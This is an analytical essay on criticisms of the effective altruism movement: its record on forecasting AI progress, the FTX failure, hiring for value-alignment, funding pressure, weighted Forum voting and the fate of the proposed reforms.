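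But these headcounts matter only to the extent that the outsiders have worked on the question. Hardly any of the 1.3 million lawyers have thought about whether AI could cause human extinction. The physicist accepts that EA may have most of the talent in fields it founded or where few others work, such as the study of wild-animal suffering. The argument is much stronger for climate change and disasters, because many outsiders have spent their careers on them.

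*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a Forum post from November 2025, offers a rule, based on the stock market, for when to break with a consensus. Share prices are often wrong, yet very few investors beat the market, because spotting a wrong price takes a lot of work and investors make mistakes of their own. Experts are fallible too, but a critic has to do better than the process by which they already correct one another. Since each dissenting view takes serious research, a person has time for only a few. The post criticizes effective altruists for holding too many, too confidently, and for trying to rebuild institutions from scratch when they could help correct the existing ones.

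The analogy has limits. Investors who spot a mispriced share can make money from it, and their trades help correct the price. Academic disciplines have no similar mechanism for correcting the neglect of a question, and almost no academics were studying existential risk when EA took it up. The rule suits climate change, where there is a large field to disagree with, better than the early study of AI risk.

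In the comments, a researcher with about ten AI-related publications gave both academia and the EA Forum an A minus, and called the Forum better at seeing what is important. The post's author gave academia an A plus and the Forum "maybe" a B minus, but gave the Forum an F for its thinking about human-level AI. The author said many members had never heard that most AI experts doubt language models will scale to that level, and that some openly mocked people who share this doubt. The researcher disagreed, and named well-known forecasters in the community who discuss the possibility that language models won't scale that far and give it a substantial probability. These grades are only impressions, and what the movement has got right and wrong is a better test of its thinking.

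### The failure to foresee FTX

The Future Fund was a grantmaker, funded by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, that aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. After FTX collapsed in late 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone connected with the fund had seen "the existential risk to… Future Fund". He therefore doubted that such people could predict existential risks to humanity, which are more distant and far more complex. ConcernedEAs quoted the passage near the start of their essay.

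Halstead called this one of the more "daft" points a serious person had made about the crash. An existential risk to a fund is only a risk that it may have to close. Effective altruists had put a huge number of hours into studying risks to humanity and very few into risks to the fund, so Halstead thought their failure with the fund was weak evidence about their work on extinction.

Other commenters thought Cowen had a point even without the play on words, because an organisation that promised to look after the distant future had not lasted a year. Some compared this to climate scientists building their headquarters on a flood plain and not insuring it. One commenter imagined a forecaster warning of a new "pigeon flu", and argued that we should largely ignore the warning if the forecaster had wrongly predicted every recent pandemic, discount it somewhat if they had made elementary mistakes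 in a statistics paper, and discount it hardly at all if they were bad at video games. The commenter put the FTX failure in the same class as the statistics mistakes. That seems about right, since the failure is evidence that effective altruists judged risks to themselves poorly, but it has little bearing on how likely an engineered pandemic is.

This failure was also hard to avoid entirely, since professional investors missed the fraud at FTX too. The Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas, and another commenter pointed out that nobody, including Cowen, seems to have proposed investigating FTX. But even without predicting fraud, effective altruists could have learned from almost anyone with experience of finance that a three-year-old crypto company's promises of billions might not be kept.

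### The record on AI and pandemics

In 2026 a blogger who works at Forethought, a research organisation close to EA, argued on the Forum that the movement's record is very good. The blogger said effective altruists had warned about AI when most people dismissed it, warned about pandemics before COVID-19, and stressed the value of health aid long before the Trump administration cut it. The blogger also said they had accepted longtermism because the arguments for it were strong.

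Commenters objected to several items on this list. Longtermism is largely a commitment to certain values, so counting it as a success assumes that the movement was right. Critics had long complained that effective altruists neglected politics, and the damage to aid came from a political decision. Public-health agencies and epidemiologists had also warned of pandemics for decades, so on this item effective altruists and outside experts were both right.

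AI is the best example, because effective altruists took it seriously when many AI researchers did not. Critics objected to "AI 2027", a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, made a dramatised video of it. One commenter saw the scenario as typical of a vice in EA, where people take partly invented numbers, put them in a simple model and present the alarming output as research. Another found the confident presentation absurd, because the forecasters had postponed their date to 2029 within months, but gave them credit for changing it.

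The forecasts then moved earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead (not the climate researcher) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August the same three wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original forecasting method, though serviceable, had "huge weaknesses". In November Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues shortened their timelines again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

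Their main new evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. So the commenter was right to distrust the model, but it was wrong because it underestimated AI progress, and the scenario that looked absurd in 2025 has held up fairly well.

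*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in "AI 2027" overall. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7% chance of such a success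 by the end of 2027.

This is a success for people who expected fast progress, many of them effective altruists. It also counts against simply following the majority of specialists, since anyone who adopted the typical AI researcher's view in 2024 would have been badly wrong about mathematics. It is weaker evidence that EA's way of forming beliefs works, because Todd scored superforecasters, experts, company leaders and himself, but not effective altruists as a group. Many people also joined the movement because they already expected powerful AI, so some of its success on this question may reflect who joined rather than how members reason.

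A good record of predicting the speed of AI progress also doesn't show that someone is right about the danger. A person can correctly predict that AI will master mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will escape human control. The best data on this come from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

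The tournament also gives a reason not to assume that people who forecast well on one subject will do so on another. On four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for superforecasters. On green technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, when the institute plans to test whether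 people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

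## How dissent is filtered, and what became of the reforms

ConcernedEAs blame the shortage of dissent in effective altruism on hiring, money and the Forum's voting rules. Any of these could keep objections from reaching decision-makers even if everyone wanted to hear them.

### Hiring people who agree

Cremer argues that value-alignment makes it harder for a movement to notice its mistakes. A movement working on such uncertain questions will make some, and people who share an assumption are badly placed to see that it is wrong. Cremer grants that people who agree on goals and methods spend less time arguing, which gives a movement that wants the most good per dollar a reason to prefer them. Leaders also tend to pick colleagues and grantees who think as they do. Because members prize intelligence, someone puzzled by a leader's decision may keep quiet for fear of looking slow. Those who feel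 out of place leave or never join, so the next round of hiring draws on a narrower group.

Cremer found no concise public definition of "value-aligned", although leading EA organisations used the term often. Surveys suggest that members hold similar moral views. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2019, 81% leaned towards consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Only 3% leaned towards deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, compared with 25% of philosophers. Hiring may not have caused this uniformity, since a movement about doing the most good would attract consequentialists anyway. Cremer based much of the argument on personal experience between 2015 and 2020, and did not claim to know how strong the effect was.

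John Halstead had worked in organisations that mixed effective altruists with other people, and found that this made things "much harder". Two colleagues will struggle to run a programme together if one thinks that stopping AI progress would be good and the other thinks it would be bad. ConcernedEAs accepted that people who work together need some agreement, but said that EA asks for far too much of it and hides this behind the neutral-sounding term "value-aligned". In their view, people are expected to accept a package that includes utilitarianism, longtermism and the habit of putting probabilities on beliefs, although someone can want to do the most good without accepting any of these.

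The two sides also cited different research. Halstead pointed to one paper suggesting that a group's performance depends mainly on its members' intelligence, not on things like gender diversity, and to another listing the costs of diverse teams. ConcernedEAs relied on two summaries of the wider literature. Ability and diversity can both matter, because a group's accuracy depends on how good its members are and on whether they all make the same mistakes.

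Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. Three like-minded specialists all answer 56, so each is wrong by 6, and so is their average. Three people from different fields answer 38, 52 and 69. Their individual errors average 11, but the average of their answers is 53, which is wrong by only 3. If a shared bias had pushed all three answers up by 20, their average would have been wrong by 23. So people with different backgrounds help only if their errors differ too, and those errors may not differ much if everyone learned the subject from the same reading list.

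This arithmetic applies to judging a question, whereas Halstead was mostly talking about carrying out a plan. An organisation could hire people who agree with it to run a programme, and ask people who disagree whether the programme is a good idea. Some reforms in *Doing EA Better* would do roughly this, such as having outside experts check policy recommendations before EA organisations promote them.

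Different kinds of diversity can also conflict. A commenter on Young's list of possible reforms put the share of effective altruists on the right or centre-right at 3%. The commenter suspected that recruiting for diversity of race, gender and sexuality in rich countries would make the movement even more uniform politically.

### Fear of losing funding

According to ConcernedEAs, grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had started or expanded almost every EA organisation. Prominent funders had said that they valued pluralism and that applicants should feel free to share their real views. ConcernedEAs believed the funders were sincere but didn't trust this assurance. They saw few deep critiques among the funded projects, and the grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions. They had also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers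 weren't value-aligned enough. Since funders know one another, an applicant might expect a heretical answer given to one funder to reach the rest.

The small number of funded critiques is by itself weak evidence that grantmakers filter out dissent. If 2 grants in 100 go to deep critiques, grantmakers may have turned down dozens of others, or only three people may have applied. Comparing success rates would help, but it would miss the most worried critics, who never apply.

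"Democratising Risk" is the main case in which critics report actual pressure. According to ConcernedEAs, several senior figures tried to stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing the paper, largely because they feared it would offend powerful funders. The dispute seriously divided the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge during 2021. The paper went through 27 revisions, with almost as many reviewers, to make it conciliatory enough for effective altruists to take seriously. Some readers still called it combative or accused Cremer and Kemp of bad faith. ConcernedEAs report that the two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

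This is the critics' account, and they don't name the senior figures or the funders, or allege that any funder asked anyone to suppress the paper. If it is right, researchers pressured colleagues because of how they guessed funders would react. A funder's promise to tolerate criticism does little to stop this, because the pressure comes from people trying to protect their own grants.

Halstead asked which other major critiques had appeared under pseudonyms or brought their authors serious personal consequences. In a critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he and a co-author had argued that most of EA's spending was highly suboptimal. He said the movement had rewarded him for it because people thought the arguments were good. ConcernedEAs answered that a well-known researcher at a core EA organisation is in a poor position to judge how others fare. They conceded that their definition of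 a deep critique should have taken the author's seniority into account. They offered their own anonymous essay as another example, and pointed to commenters who said they had kept quiet for fear of losing access to EA funding and events.

They also argued that there are few examples because frightened people don't publish. That is true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone were frightened. People also use pseudonyms for other reasons. One person who wrote a critical post about sex and dating within the community under a pseudonym said that spreading power more widely would not have persuaded them to use their real name. We would learn much more from an anonymous survey asking grant applicants what they had left out, and why, than from either side's examples.

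### Votes on the Forum

On the EA Forum, votes from users with more karma count for more. According to the forum's *Vote strength* page, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 from anyone with at least 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. ConcernedEAs complained that some users could have 16 times the voting power of others. In January 2023 a commenter on Young's list thought that nobody's strong vote was yet worth more than 9, so the actual gap was probably smaller than ConcernedEAs suggested, though still large.

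In an example from ConcernedEAs, 13 new users vote a comment up and two users with 10,000 karma cast strong votes against it. The strong votes count for 9 points each, so the comment scores −5 (13 − 18), whereas it would score +11 if all votes counted equally. A newcomer who saw a score of −5 from 15 votes would assume that five people liked the comment and ten disliked it. Because the Forum hides comments that score low enough, two people could hide a comment that 13 others found useful.

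Howard asked Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes (*Poll*, 2025). One commenter was less worried about the weights than about how freely people use strong votes. Three strong downvotes of −9, −8 and −7 outweigh nine ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each, leaving a score of −6, which the commenter recalled as low enough to hide a comment. The commenter suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when determining what to hide. The three downvotes would then count as −9, −2 and −2, so the comment would score +5 and stay visible.

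Toby Tremlett, who helps run the Forum, defended the current system, saying that it helps keep moderation manageable, that karma is an imperfect but useful sign of good judgement, and that most posts with negative scores deserve them. Another user replied that Reddit's forum for Excel users is about three times as active and that volunteers moderate it, though someone else pointed out that it never has to cope with anything like the collapse of FTX. Several people said they had seen posts that argued well for unpopular views do well.

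After arguing against claims about race and genetics, one critic of the system saw their older posts lose points too, which reduced their voting power. The critic had largely left the Forum, and warned that a poll of those who remained would favour the status quo. The Forum's rules forbid retaliatory voting, and administrators can look up who cast votes if they suspect mass downvoting, but a few hostile votes are hard to detect.

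Another commenter proposed checking whether the most upvoted posts agree with the views of the users with the most karma, which would be a good test. The examples show that a small minority can hide a comment, but not how often this happens or whether it happens mostly to critics.

### Inviting criticism and acting on it

In a footnote to *Doing EA Better*, ConcernedEAs borrow four standards for a scientific community from the philosopher Helen Longino. Such a community should have recognised channels for criticism, share standards of judgement, respond to criticism, and treat its members as intellectual equals. They think EA does much better on the first two than on the last two. Defenders of EA mostly point to its channels for criticism, which helps to explain why the two sides disagree so sharply.

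The movement's channels for criticism are unusually good. In 2022 the Forum held a $120,000 contest for criticism of the movement's leading views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in a contest for challenges to its own views on AI. A blogger who held unorthodox views on AI for years reports losing no friends over them and more than once reaching the final round for jobs that involved writing about AI. The blogger also says that effective altruists take criticism much better from people who know the movement's customs, and that some of the harshest popular critiques would probably have been received less well if their authors had been less famous.

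ConcernedEAs say that EA resists deep critiques but welcomes shallow ones, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher.

When ConcernedEAs republished this part of their essay, a reader asked for at least one concrete example of a high-quality deep critique that the movement had neglected. Another reader named "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", a 2022 contest entry that ConcernedEAs had also cited. The entry, written under a pseudonym, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, months before FTX collapsed, but it won no prize. The first reader thought it would have had more impact if it had spent less time on conflicts of interest in general and said plainly that crypto was bad, though someone else thought it had said that.

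This is a good example of a neglected warning, but people picked it out in hindsight. Contest judges had to choose among many entries without knowing what would happen, and a fair test would also count the alarming entries that turned out to be wrong. ConcernedEAs call the case illustrative and don't rest their argument on it.

Other readers objected that a community should welcome good criticism, not all deep criticism. One asked whether ConcernedEAs would be as keen on right-wing attacks as on left-wing ones. Another doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt, as the philosopher Alice Crary has called EA. These are fair points about funding, but they don't excuse dismissing a critic for "bad epistemics" without saying what is wrong with the critic's argument.

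Thorstad, the philosopher who has questioned EA's reliance on unreviewed work, gave the movement considerable credit in *Getting it right* in March 2026. Forum users had discussed Thorstad's work in at least 115 posts, and EA groups often invite Thorstad to speak. One funder, Manifund, gave Thorstad's blog twice the amount requested within a day. Thorstad concludes that very few groups do as much to promote criticism of their own views, and that EA's internal critics are "surprisingly numerous and well-treated" compared with those in other communities.

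The praise has limits. Thorstad grants that many critics feel they have not been treated as they would like. Thorstad also says that effective altruists have often heeded internal criticism, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result, and does not retract any earlier objection to how EA forms its beliefs. The post draws on a theory that people argue best in groups whose members hold different opinions and can disagree openly. Thorstad credits effective altruists with the open disagreement and says that it helps to prevent the usual problems of homogeneous groups, but this does not amount to calling EA diverse.

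Thorstad's experience is strong evidence against the idea that EA funders refuse to support critics. It is weaker evidence about people with precarious incomes, like most of the ConcernedEAs.

### What became of the proposals

Young's list of reforms for readers to vote on includes a marker, now at 23 points, to show where the unwanted ones begin. The proposals above it include engaging more with disaster research, futures studies, and science and technology studies (51 points) and trying job advertisements aimed at outside experts (32). Those below it include giving peer-reviewed research more credence than blog posts by EA-friendly authors (13) and giving every user's karma equal weight (12). Readers cast these votes under the weighted system, so the poll was a poor way to judge that system. However, an option to let each reader choose how the site calculates scores got 51.

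Support for the proposals depended heavily on their wording. At one point, a proposal that EA institutions should "select for diversity" in hiring had an agreement score of −21, while one that they should aim to be less politically and demographically homogeneous had +27. One commenter explained that people can support a goal if they like at least one way of reaching it, whereas "select for diversity" sounded like sometimes passing over the best candidate. Reformers seem to have had more support for their aims than for their methods.

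ConcernedEAs kept arguing for their proposals, including in a reply to the blogger Ozy Brennan in March 2023, but that post scored only 2 points. The more official response was a reform project led by Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Forum and the movement's main conferences. She worked with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly everything Forum users had written about reform in the previous year. A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* doubted that the group could be impartial, because it overlapped with CEA's staff.

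Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, reported few "clear wins" and said that thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given reform would help or harm. The group produced advice on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, along with lessons from organisations whose leaders had gone badly wrong. The work took about two person-months, and they regretted first calling it a "taskforce", which made it sound more official than it was. Wise and Gooen (2023), in *Further possible projects on EA reform*, listed other ideas and left most of them for anyone who wanted to take them up.

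The finished advice is mostly about how organisations govern themselves. None of it deals with wider reading lists, commissioning peer-reviewed research or hiring outside specialists, so the project did not publicly respond to the proposed reforms that bear most directly on insularity. Individual organisations may still have changed their courses and hiring. In 2025 one commenter thought that parts of EA, particularly its AI work, had become much more pluralistic in the past few years. ConcernedEAs also wanted EA events to invite academics who disagree with the movement, and EA funders to support critics. Thorstad's experience suggests that both happen to some extent, but it does not suggest that the essay was the cause.

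ConcernedEAs wanted the Forum to adopt equal votes within three months, but votes were still weighted in 2025, and the Forum does not seem to have announced any change since.

Reducing the movement's dependence on a few funders has gone no better. Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders would clearly help but would be harder to achieve. ConcernedEAs wanted large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds to split into smaller independent bodies within three years, by January 2026. Instead, EA Funds announced in 2025 that it would become part of CEA, and one Forum user estimated that CEA got about 80% of its budget from Open Philanthropy. ConcernedEAs also asked EA institutions to halve their reliance on EA funders and tech billionaires within five years, by January 2028.

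Democratic control of funds met the most resistance. Halstead objected that if effective altruists could vote on how to spend Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion, many other people would want a vote, and money for unpopular causes such as farm animals would fall to almost nothing. ConcernedEAs replied that they had never proposed an open vote. They suggested that members might qualify by keeping a giving pledge, working for an EA organisation or taking an active part in a conference, and that a random sample of them could advise on part of one fund. That would make a takeover unlikely, but the conditions test commitment to EA, so the panel would mostly spread power among insiders.

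*Debate Poll* (Chu, 2025) proposed electing some of EA's leaders, which again raised the question of who would vote. One commenter saw no reasonable way to define the electorate. Another pointed out that the US Chess Federation lets anyone join for a fee and doesn't worry that checkers players will take it over. EA groups in the Nordic countries already elect their boards, and a staff member at EA Netherlands suggested that national groups could send delegates to elect CEA's board. Wise had noticed that some officers of the Nordic groups had little experience because members had elected them less than a year earlier. Others preferred panels of randomly chosen members, because ten people could each spend 20 hours on a decision in the same total time as 100 voters spending two hours each. CEA has not publicly adopted either system for choosing its own leaders.
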